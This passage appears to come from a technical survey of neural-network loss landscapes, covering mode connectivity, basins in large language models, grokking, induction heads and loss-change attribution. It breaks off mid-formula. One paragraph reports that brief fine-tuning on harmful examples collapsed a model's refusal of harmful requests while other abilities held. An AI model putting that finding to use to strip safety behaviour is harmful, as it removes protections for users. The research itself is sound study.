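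Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions found by SGD lie in the same basin once their units are suitably reordered, and they found support for this in wide, shallow networks. Checking every order is impossible, since a single layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ of them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa presented three faster methods in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). One of them pairs units with similar weights. Reordering a layer also rearranges the weights into the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until no further change improves the match, which takes seconds to minutes. After reordering units with these methods, they found no loss barrier on straight lines between independently trained ResNets.

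The methods still failed for narrow networks, and Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that reordering is necessary but not the whole explanation. In the two-unit network, for example, reordering lowers the barrier between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) only from 0.5 to 0.125. Removing the barrier also requires flipping the signs of a unit's weights, which leaves a linear network's output unchanged but generally changes a ReLU network's. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) also reports that merging models by Ainsworth and colleagues' method reduced performance much more than their paper suggested.

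The conjecture has several versions. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak one, in which each pair of networks has a reordering that connects the two, from a strong one, in which each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others, putting them all in one basin. The weak version doesn't guarantee the strong one, because matching networks B and C to A may leave B and C badly matched to each other.

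If two networks remain separate after reordering, they may also behave differently. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), earlier work proved that models that cannot be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar, so networks in separate basins can use different strategies for the same task.

### Other kinds of models and the choice of optimiser

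Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, looked for low-loss paths between two diffusion models that generate pictures of flowers, and between two copies of NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. Their method moves a few layers a short way towards the other solution, retrains the network until its loss is low again, and repeats this thousands of times. It also rescales the weights at each step, because averaging two independent sets of weights with mean zero halves their variance, which hinders the retraining.

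| Worst value along the path | New method | Draxler and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, training loss | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion model, test loss | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| NanoCLIP, training loss | 0.09 | 6.69 |
| NanoCLIP, training accuracy | 95% | 5% |

The diffusion path has a much lower training loss than the older method's path, but its highest test loss is only slightly lower. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 models along it. Images from the middle of the path generally scored worse than those from the ends on a standard comparison with real images, although the training loss was about the same. The experiment covers only one pair of each kind of model, and some layers did not quite reach their target weights. For the diffusion model, crossing the remaining gap in a straight line raised the loss to 0.038, from a previous maximum of 0.034.

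The optimiser also affects how high the loss rises along paths between solutions. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four small networks on MNIST with SGD and with L-BFGS, a method that uses estimates of curvature to choose its steps. They searched for paths between 300 pairs of solutions for each network and optimiser. L-BFGS reached lower training losses, but the paths between its solutions rose to higher losses than those between SGD solutions in every network except an autoencoder, which overfitted little. This held even when they stopped training at the lowest test loss, where both methods did about equally well.

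Yu and Morozov compared the highest loss on each path, not how far the loss rose above its value at the endpoints. L-BFGS solutions have a lower training loss, so the difference in training-loss barriers is larger than the reported heights suggest. However, L-BFGS also produced larger weights, which can make wrong answers more confident and raise the cross-entropy along paths between solutions. This might partly explain the higher losses on its paths.

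### Basins in large language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "basin" to mean the region around a single model where its test scores barely change. They added Gaussian noise to every parameter of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, then tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, meaning whether they refused harmful requests.

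For Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 left the safety score at 100%, and noise of 0.0015 left mathematics at 84% and general knowledge at 76%. Coding fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003, to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. The basin widened with model size. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-parameter model had one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Chen and colleagues claim that, at a noise level of 0.01, over 90% of directions leave the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their measurements, in which the score stayed constant only up to 0.001.

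The flat floor depends on how performance is measured. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so a model can become less confident without losing points. When Chen and colleagues scored the model on the probabilities of the answers instead, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. They still argue that the basin is more than a side effect of scoring, because the noise often changed an answer's wording while its conclusion stayed correct.

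Most random directions did little damage, but when Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every score collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Moving towards an official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had much the same effect as random noise, but ten training steps on harmful examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while the other scores held up.

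They also derive a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Let p be the model's average score, between 0 and 1, under noise of standard deviation σ, and let d be the distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters. The new average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61 if d = 0.003 and 0.24 if d = 0.006. These distances are tiny. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion parameters moves the model a total distance of about 250, over 80,000 times as far as the first of them. The guarantee also covers only the average over noisy copies, and the model itself might do worse.

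Adding noise to a model's weights during training can enlarge its basin. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with such noise at every step, and it lost less of its earlier performance in later fine-tuning than models trained with Adam, SAM or dropout. The basin also widened during pre-training, and they suggest that it may keep widening after the loss has nearly stopped falling. However, they cite 2025 work by Springer and others suggesting that models with too much pre-training are less robust to such noise and harder to fine-tune.

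## Models with equal loss that behave differently

Two solutions with the same loss may or may not compute the same function, whether they lie in one basin or in separate ones. In the two-parameter network, every solution with zero loss computes y = x, but a slightly more flexible network can fit its training data perfectly with several different functions.

Suppose the network has a second input, so that its output is b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂). The target is x₁, and the two inputs are equal in all the training data. If b = 1, any weights with a₁ + a₂ = 1 give a training loss of zero. On a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the weights (a₁, a₂) = (1, 0) give the right answer, 1. The weights (0, 1) give −1, with a loss of 2, and (½, ½) give 0, with a loss of ½.

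### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built the same kind of ambiguity into a task for transformers. The network classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false, and two rules fit the training data. The first requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second, correct nesting, also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left. Every true example in the training data satisfies both rules, and every false example breaks both.

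| String | Correct nesting | Equal counts | Starts with an opening bracket | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true | training |
| `())` | false | false | true | training |
| `())(()` | false | true | true | held-out test |
| `)()(` | false | true | false | held-out test |

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All of the networks classified at least 99% of new strings from the training distribution correctly. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. One cluster of networks answered true almost every time, as the counting rule requires, while another mostly answered false. The experiment matches the networks by accuracy instead of loss, but a network that applied either the counting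 rule or the nesting rule with complete confidence would have zero loss on the training distribution.

A small third cluster answered true whenever the held-out string began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have been using that rule on strings like those in training, because it gets half of the false examples wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on data like their training data. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had for a time during training scored about as well on the held-out strings as the third cluster, which supports this explanation. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay ended up following the rule on held-out strings.

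Depth and weight decay most influenced which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones. So even if training tends to find simple functions, which rule is simpler depends on the network.

### Different heuristics in different basins

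Fine-tuned language models can also split into groups that follow different rules, and these groups can lie in separate basins. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. In one task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another. A model that only compares words would wrongly conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the dog was scared by the cat. A diagnostic set of such sentence pairs shows which models rely on this shortcut.

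The models formed two clusters. On ordinary test data, loss stayed low along straight lines between models in the same cluster, but lines between clusters crossed loss barriers. Models in the smaller cluster tended to ignore word order and sentence structure. Those in the larger cluster used structure but were more prone to accepting any statement that appears as a grammatical unit inside the first sentence, which is also a mistake. Cluster membership predicted performance on the word-overlap test much better than sharpness did. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in a task that involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

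The clusters were found using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the straight line between two models. If the loss at equally spaced points along the line is 1.0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss at the middle point is 0.4 higher than at the points on either side.

Longer training did not bring the clusters together. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more settled there. Trying to reorder the units didn't help either, because the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues left them in their original order. The experiment links basins to strategies, but it isn't a clean case of equal loss because the clusters also differed in their performance on ordinary test data.

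In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) change one attribute of the inputs at a time, such as the background of a photograph, and check whether a model's loss rises. They call two models mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same changes. "Mechanism" here refers to the attributes a model relies on, so two models that work differently internally can still count as similar.

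Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered units. They showed this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and otherwise relied on experiments with images, though later work sometimes cites it as a proven result. Curved low-loss paths can still join solutions with different mechanisms, as results like Nguyen's imply for networks with enough spare parameters. Simple curves were enough in Lubana's experiments.

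In the network with two inputs, the settings (a₁, a₂, b) = (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1) compute the same function, but the straight line between them has a loss barrier of ½. This is why the conjecture must allow for symmetries. The settings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) rely on different inputs, yet the training loss is zero all along the line between them. The converse of the conjecture is therefore false, since a straight low-loss path doesn't prove that two models work the same way.

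Lubana and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning changes which features a network relies on. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, many of which had a small added box whose position indicated the class, and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their original weights and still relied on the box. A large learning rate led to a loss barrier between the original and fine-tuned weights, and the networks then ignored the box.

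This suggested a method that creates a barrier by training the network to have a high loss on the line between its old and new weights. The method also trains the network to represent images of a class in the same way with and without the box. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. For both methods, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them.

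| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right position, image replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on images without boxes, so testing only on such images wouldn't reveal the difference. The improvement required both parts of the method. A barrier alone doesn't ensure that the new mechanism is the desired one.

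### Equal pretraining loss and unequal transfer

Developers often compare language models by their pretraining loss on held-out text, because a lower loss usually goes with better performance on other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this relationship in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained transformers to fill in missing words in sentences from a random grammar, then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its activations to identify parts of the sentences' grammatical structure.

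| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst results, because the classifier can use only the word probabilities and not the richer signals inside a trained network. Differences also appeared with normal training, not just with the second training method, which may never be used in practice. Accuracy kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

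In the bracket task, networks that performed equally well gave different answers on new inputs. Here the networks make nearly the same predictions but differ in what further training can do with their internal signals. The two-parameter network shows how this can happen. The settings (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both compute y = x. If the target changes to y = 2x, both have a loss of 0.5. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05, the loss falls to 0.403 from the first setting and to 0.019 from the second.

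Liu and colleagues found that flatter models transferred better. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). On a third task, the trace was 8.0 for the normally trained model and 19.3 for the spoiled one. They also proved, under assumptions about the shape of the set of minima, that the noise in SGD moves a network towards minima with a smaller trace. In the two-parameter example, however, the steeper solution adapts faster, so flatness does not help in every kind of further training.

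Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) provide more realistic evidence in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters on real text with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them. The table shows OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens. The benchmark column gives their average accuracy, before fine-tuning, on five tests of language understanding and common sense.

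| Weight decay | Validation loss | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, the model with the lowest validation loss had the worst average result of the three. The models with weight decay of 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better, and 0.3 gave the best result. The group contained only four training runs, and the model with weight decay of 0.1 came from an earlier study. But Han and colleagues also found cases among smaller Llama-2 models where those with higher pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning.

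Stronger weight decay made information such as a text's topic easier for a simple classifier to extract from the models' internal activations. It also lowered the rank of some attention matrices and reduced overfitting. Han and colleagues note that these explanations are only correlational, because they could not change one property while holding the others fixed.

### When the loss does predict performance

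The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared losses on different datasets across more than 6,000 checkpoints of language models. For a given training set, the points fell close to a single curve:

L_test ≈ K(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

Here L_val is the loss on general text and L_test is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two E's are the lowest losses that a model trained on this data can reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. For example, if K = 2 and κ = 1, lowering L_val by 0.1 lowers L_test by 0.2.

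They then changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the models moved to a new curve. Changing the training data had a large effect. The tokenizer and the architecture had much smaller effects, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost none. This implies that two models trained on the same data to the same loss should have similar losses on many other tasks. The table shows some of their comparisons of Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. The models have about 420 million parameters, and the last four columns are losses on test questions.

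| Model and training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.31 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 3.73 |
| Mamba, The Pile | 3.32 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.14 |

The first two models are close on three of the four tests, despite their different architectures. The last two have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text but were trained on different data. The model trained on C4 does better on HellaSwag and PIQA and worse on ARC-Easy and MMLU. These two models' average losses over all five tests in the original comparison are 4.75 and 4.70, so the averages don't show most of the difference.

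These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues for two reasons. First, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning, and before fine-tuning the OLMo-2 models also did better on benchmarks when their loss was lower. Second, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried only weight decay values of 0.033 and 0.1, while the surprising results of Han and colleagues came from values of 0.3 and above. The results are also compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured how well a new classifier could use a model's internal signals, which a test without further training does not measure.

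The bracket task's training data leave one question entirely open, and its test consists only of strings for which the answer matters. A large collection of text probably leaves fewer such questions open. An ordinary benchmark also mixes many kinds of example, so two models could disagree on a few unusual inputs and still have similar benchmark losses.

Fine-tuning and different data can't explain the 0.46 gap between Mamba and Llama on ARC-Easy, so some of the conflict remains. It's also unclear whether language models with equal loss would agree on diagnostic tests like the one that separated the BERT models, because the benchmarks in *LLMs on the Line* were not designed to distinguish one rule from another.

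### From data to structure to generalisation

In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training data shape a model's internal structure and that this structure shapes how the model generalises. They conclude that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended, requires understanding both links. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet develop a mathematical version of this idea that aims to work out what training data would produce a desired form of generalisation.

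The bracket task supports the argument's starting premise, that good performance on the training data does not settle how a model behaves elsewhere. The ambiguity in this task may be artificial, and a developer who notices it can remove it by adding a few strings like `)(` to the training data with the right answer. But it is hard to anticipate every open question in the training data of a large language model.

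The next premise is that a model's internal structure determines how it generalises. This is trivially true if "structure" means the exact values of all the parameters, since they fix the output for every input. The premise is useful only if a simpler description, such as a list of what particular attention heads do, is enough to predict behaviour on new inputs. Li and colleagues found some support for this. Certain heads in their networks detected where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the held-out strings. But when the researchers disabled heads of this kind, they found that some had been making the networks less likely to apply the rule, so a structure can predict a behaviour without causing it.

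Models with different internal structures can also perform similarly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that one training run on another bracket task reached comparable accuracy with specialised attention in a different layer. If this is common, an internal difference between two models won't be enough to tell whether they will generalise differently.

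The argument also requires that data shape the structure. Wang and Murfet tested this by giving some tokens more or less weight when training a small language model. They chose the tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how strongly each part of the model should respond to a small change in the data. Reweighting the tokens sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, which continues patterns that occurred earlier in a text. In the bracket task, similar changes to the data changed the share of networks that learned each rule.

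When the data leave several strategies possible, depth, weight decay or chance can also affect which one a network learns. Li and colleagues used the same distribution of strings for all 270 networks, and Juneja and colleagues' BERT models differed only in their random seeds, yet in both cases the networks learned different strategies. Controlling the data may therefore change the odds of a behaviour without guaranteeing it. Wang and Murfet also point out that some internal changes may be impossible to produce with any of the available changes to the data.

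Wang and Murfet's method for choosing the data uses the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that favours parameters that predict the training data well. It also assumes that SGD tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which they call a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. If the hypothesis is wrong, their calculations could recommend the wrong changes to the data. The broader claim that data shapes a model's structure could still be true, since their retraining experiments tested it directly with ordinary training.

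## Learning that the average loss curve hides

A model can learn a skill abruptly without a visible drop in its loss curve, because the curve averages over many examples. Suppose the data contain 100 equally common kinds of example, each needing its own skill, and training lasts 10,000 steps. The model learns the skills one after another, with the loss on each kind falling from 1 to 0 within 100 steps. The average loss then falls by 0.01 every 100 steps, which looks like a straight line, even though the loss on any one kind of example is constant for 99% of training. With only two skills, the curve would show two obvious drops of 0.5.

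### Skills in discrete units

In practice, some skills are more common than others. Michaud and others proposed in 2023 that models learn skills in discrete units, or quanta, and that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law. Nam and colleagues summarise this proposal as an explanation of scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as a power of the data, computation or parameters used.

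Suppose each example needs one skill and has a loss of 1 until the model learns that skill. Suppose also that the k-th most common skill appears with frequency proportional to 1/k², and that the model learns a skill after a fixed number of examples that need it. If the first skill takes one unit of time to learn, the k-th takes k² units.

| Skills learned | Time | Average loss | Share of the remaining loss removed by the latest skill |
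|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.058 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |

In the long run, the loss follows a smooth power law, falling about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in training time. The network learns the hundredth skill as suddenly as the first, but the effect on the average loss is too small to notice.

Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and modelled it with a linear network that had the right skills built in. After they fitted this model to the first skill only, it accurately predicted when the ReLU network would learn the others. This supports the proposal when the data consists of separate skills, but natural text may not divide so neatly.

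Predicting a single token can also require several skills. Michaud and others called such tokens polygenic, a term biologists use for traits that depend on many genes. If five skills each lower a token's loss by 0.5 at different times, its loss curve has five small steps. With fifty skills, the curve may look smooth, so examining the loss on each token separately won't always reveal the drops.

### Slow progress under a flat curve

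The loss can also stay flat on all the data while the weights move steadily towards a solution. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed this with a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of n random numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them. The network has to find which k numbers matter. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possibilities, and a guess that includes two of the right three numbers predicts the target no better than a coin flip. Many kinds of network still learned such tasks, and the error usually stayed level for a long time before falling rapidly.

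SGD does not seem to succeed by searching at random. A random search is more likely to first succeed on its first attempt than on any other single attempt, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials. Training runs from the same initial weights also took similar times even when their random batches differed.

From the start of training, the gradient contains information about which inputs matter. For example, a single ReLU unit might have five inputs, with all weights equal to 1, and be trained on the parity of two of them. If the loss is minus the product of the target and the output, the average slope is −0.1875 for the two relevant weights and +0.0625 for the other three. Gradient descent therefore increases the relevant weights and decreases the others from the first step, even though a single ReLU unit can't compute the parity. With more inputs, the difference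 between the slopes shrinks, so detecting it takes more data or more steps.

Barak and colleagues proved that the plateau takes up most of training in a special network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum covers a separate group of inputs, only one of which is relevant. If all the weights start at 1 and the steps are tiny, the irrelevant weights stay where they are and each relevant weight v follows

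dv/dt = v^(k − 1)

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). Suppose each group has 10,000 inputs. The irrelevant inputs drown out the relevant one until v reaches about 35, at t ≈ 0.97, and the network solves the task before t = 1. So v grows 35-fold during the first 97% of training, while accuracy rises only from 50% to 51%.

A progress measure is a quantity that reveals such hidden improvement. Barak and colleagues used the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew during the plateau and distinguished networks learning a parity from networks trained on noise. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the answer to the task.

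### Grokking

When data are limited, the training loss can be close to zero long before a network does well on new data. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues gave this delay its name. They trained small transformers on some entries of a table for an operation such as division modulo 97 (where counting returns to 0 after 96), and tested them on the rest.

With half of the division table as training data, training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the missing entries barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become almost perfect, so stopping when training accuracy levelled off would have missed nearly all of this improvement. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell.

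The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another table, when the training set contained 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, the training and test curves stayed closer together.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found that even linear regression can grok. If a linear model has output a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and target (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data, the training loss depends only on a₁ + a₂. With inputs whose average square is 1, starting weights of (5, −5), a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay that shrinks both weights by 0.1% per step, the training loss falls below 0.001 within 20 steps. But on the test input (1, −1), the output is a₁ − a₂, which starts at 10 when it should be 0. Only weight decay reduces this difference,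 and it takes about 4,600 steps to bring it down to 0.1.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to a similar mismatch between the training and test landscapes. The training loss typically looks like an L when plotted against the overall size of the weights, while the test loss looks like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly but do badly on new data until its weights shrink. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

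### What forms inside the network during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned by the end of grokking and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. Its score for a candidate answer c was approximately a weighted sum of terms

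cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term equals 1 at the right answer. A single frequency is not enough to single that answer out clearly. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998, but with k = 35 it gets −0.99. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly, while removing other frequencies did no harm.

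"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" defines two progress measures. The restricted loss measures how well the final algorithm already works by keeping only the five key frequencies in the network's output. The excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network does without the algorithm.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
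|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary training loss also stayed flat during circuit formation, even though the network was switching from memorised answers to an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay drove the switch, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation. The test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers, after the algorithm was already in place.

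*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related theory by Varma and others, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. The theory correctly predicted two new effects, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to curves researchers had already seen. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on a smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops short of perfect accuracy.

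But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, but the network in Power and colleagues' division experiment grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues cite work by Thilak and others, who argue that an instability in adaptive optimisers can have a similar effect.

Calculating the restricted loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that progress measures typically depend on this kind of hindsight. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the test loss would drop, so their measures are more useful for explaining grokking than for predicting it.

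### Drops large enough to see

A sudden change appears in the average loss if it affects enough tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found such a change in transformers with two or more layers, at the same time as induction circuits formed. An induction circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each token information about the token before it. The second uses this information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the same continuation more likely. After a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace" whenever "Ada" appears again.

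Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token from its loss on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump where it fell more steeply. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump.

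Some tokens became harder to predict during the bump. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the paragraph.

Olsson and colleagues tested the link between induction heads and a model's ability to use earlier text in its predictions by making a small change to the architecture. They let each attention head match a token using information from both that token and the one before it, so a single layer could form induction heads, which normally require two layers. One-layer models then developed the ability, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

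The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each and did not disable any heads. They also note that a more general ability to combine layers might have appeared at the same time and contributed to both changes. A constant difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens doesn't mean nothing else is changing, because the loss can fall at both positions together.

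Most new skills affect far fewer tokens than induction does. If a skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 100,000, the average falls by 0.00002. Olsson and colleagues therefore expect abilities such as arithmetic to be "microscopic on the loss curve".

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how the induction-head circuit forms in a simplified setting (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of parameter space, and found that movement in only three of them accounts for the circuit. The time until the circuit appears grows with the square of the input length.

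*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes another visible drop, in masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Over a short period, some attention heads begin to focus on particular grammatical relations between words, and the loss falls steeply. The models then get better at grammar. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite this as an example of one breakthrough depending on an earlier one, which would explain why breakthroughs can't all happen at once.

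### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. Their method, projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), separates the loss by example and then divides the change in each example's loss among directions in parameter space.

The method first chooses a list of directions. At regular intervals during training, it computes the eigenvector with the largest Hessian eigenvalue among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and adds it to the list. Because the sharpest directions often reflect oscillation instead of learning, the method discards any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole of training.

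The second step assigns part of the change in each example's loss to each direction b. Between one checkpoint and the next, that part is approximately

⟨b, g⟩⟨b, Δ⟩ + ½λ⟨b, Δ⟩²

where g is the gradient of the loss on that example, Δ is the change in the parameters, and λ is the curvature of the example's loss along b. The first term is slope times distance, and the second corrects for curvature. Calculating λ for every example would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the average curvature and from how much the example's gradient changes compared with the average gradient.

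The two-parameter network's step from (0.5, 1) to (0.55, 1.025) is an example. At the starting point, the eigenvectors of the Hessian point along the a and b axes, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25 and slopes of −0.5 and −0.25. The formula gives a loss change of −0.025 + 0.00125 = −0.0238 in the a direction and −0.0062 in the b direction. The total is −0.0299, and the actual change is −0.0298.

In the third step, Kangaslahti and colleagues add up these changes over time, which gives each example a curve for each direction. For each direction, they group examples whose curves have similar shapes, leaving out those whose loss rises along that direction. The same token can therefore belong to several groups, which is how the method handles tokens that need several skills.

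They first tested the method on a three-layer transformer that added pairs of three-digit numbers. In 257 + 165 = 422, the tens digit is 2 instead of 1 because 7 + 5 carries a 1. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated thousands, hundreds, tens and ones, but didn't separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. The table shows how well different methods detected carrying, and how many of their groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

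| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Share of groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 95% | 31% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because the method regroups the digits for each of up to 50 directions and the table reports the best group. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the grouping settings for this task. Random directions reached 90% with the same number of tries, so most of the improvement in finding carries doesn't depend on the Hessian. The Hessian matters much more for finding late breakthroughs.

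The count of late breakthroughs has a problem of its own. To date a breakthrough, Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the largest value of

[f(t + 100) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − 100)]

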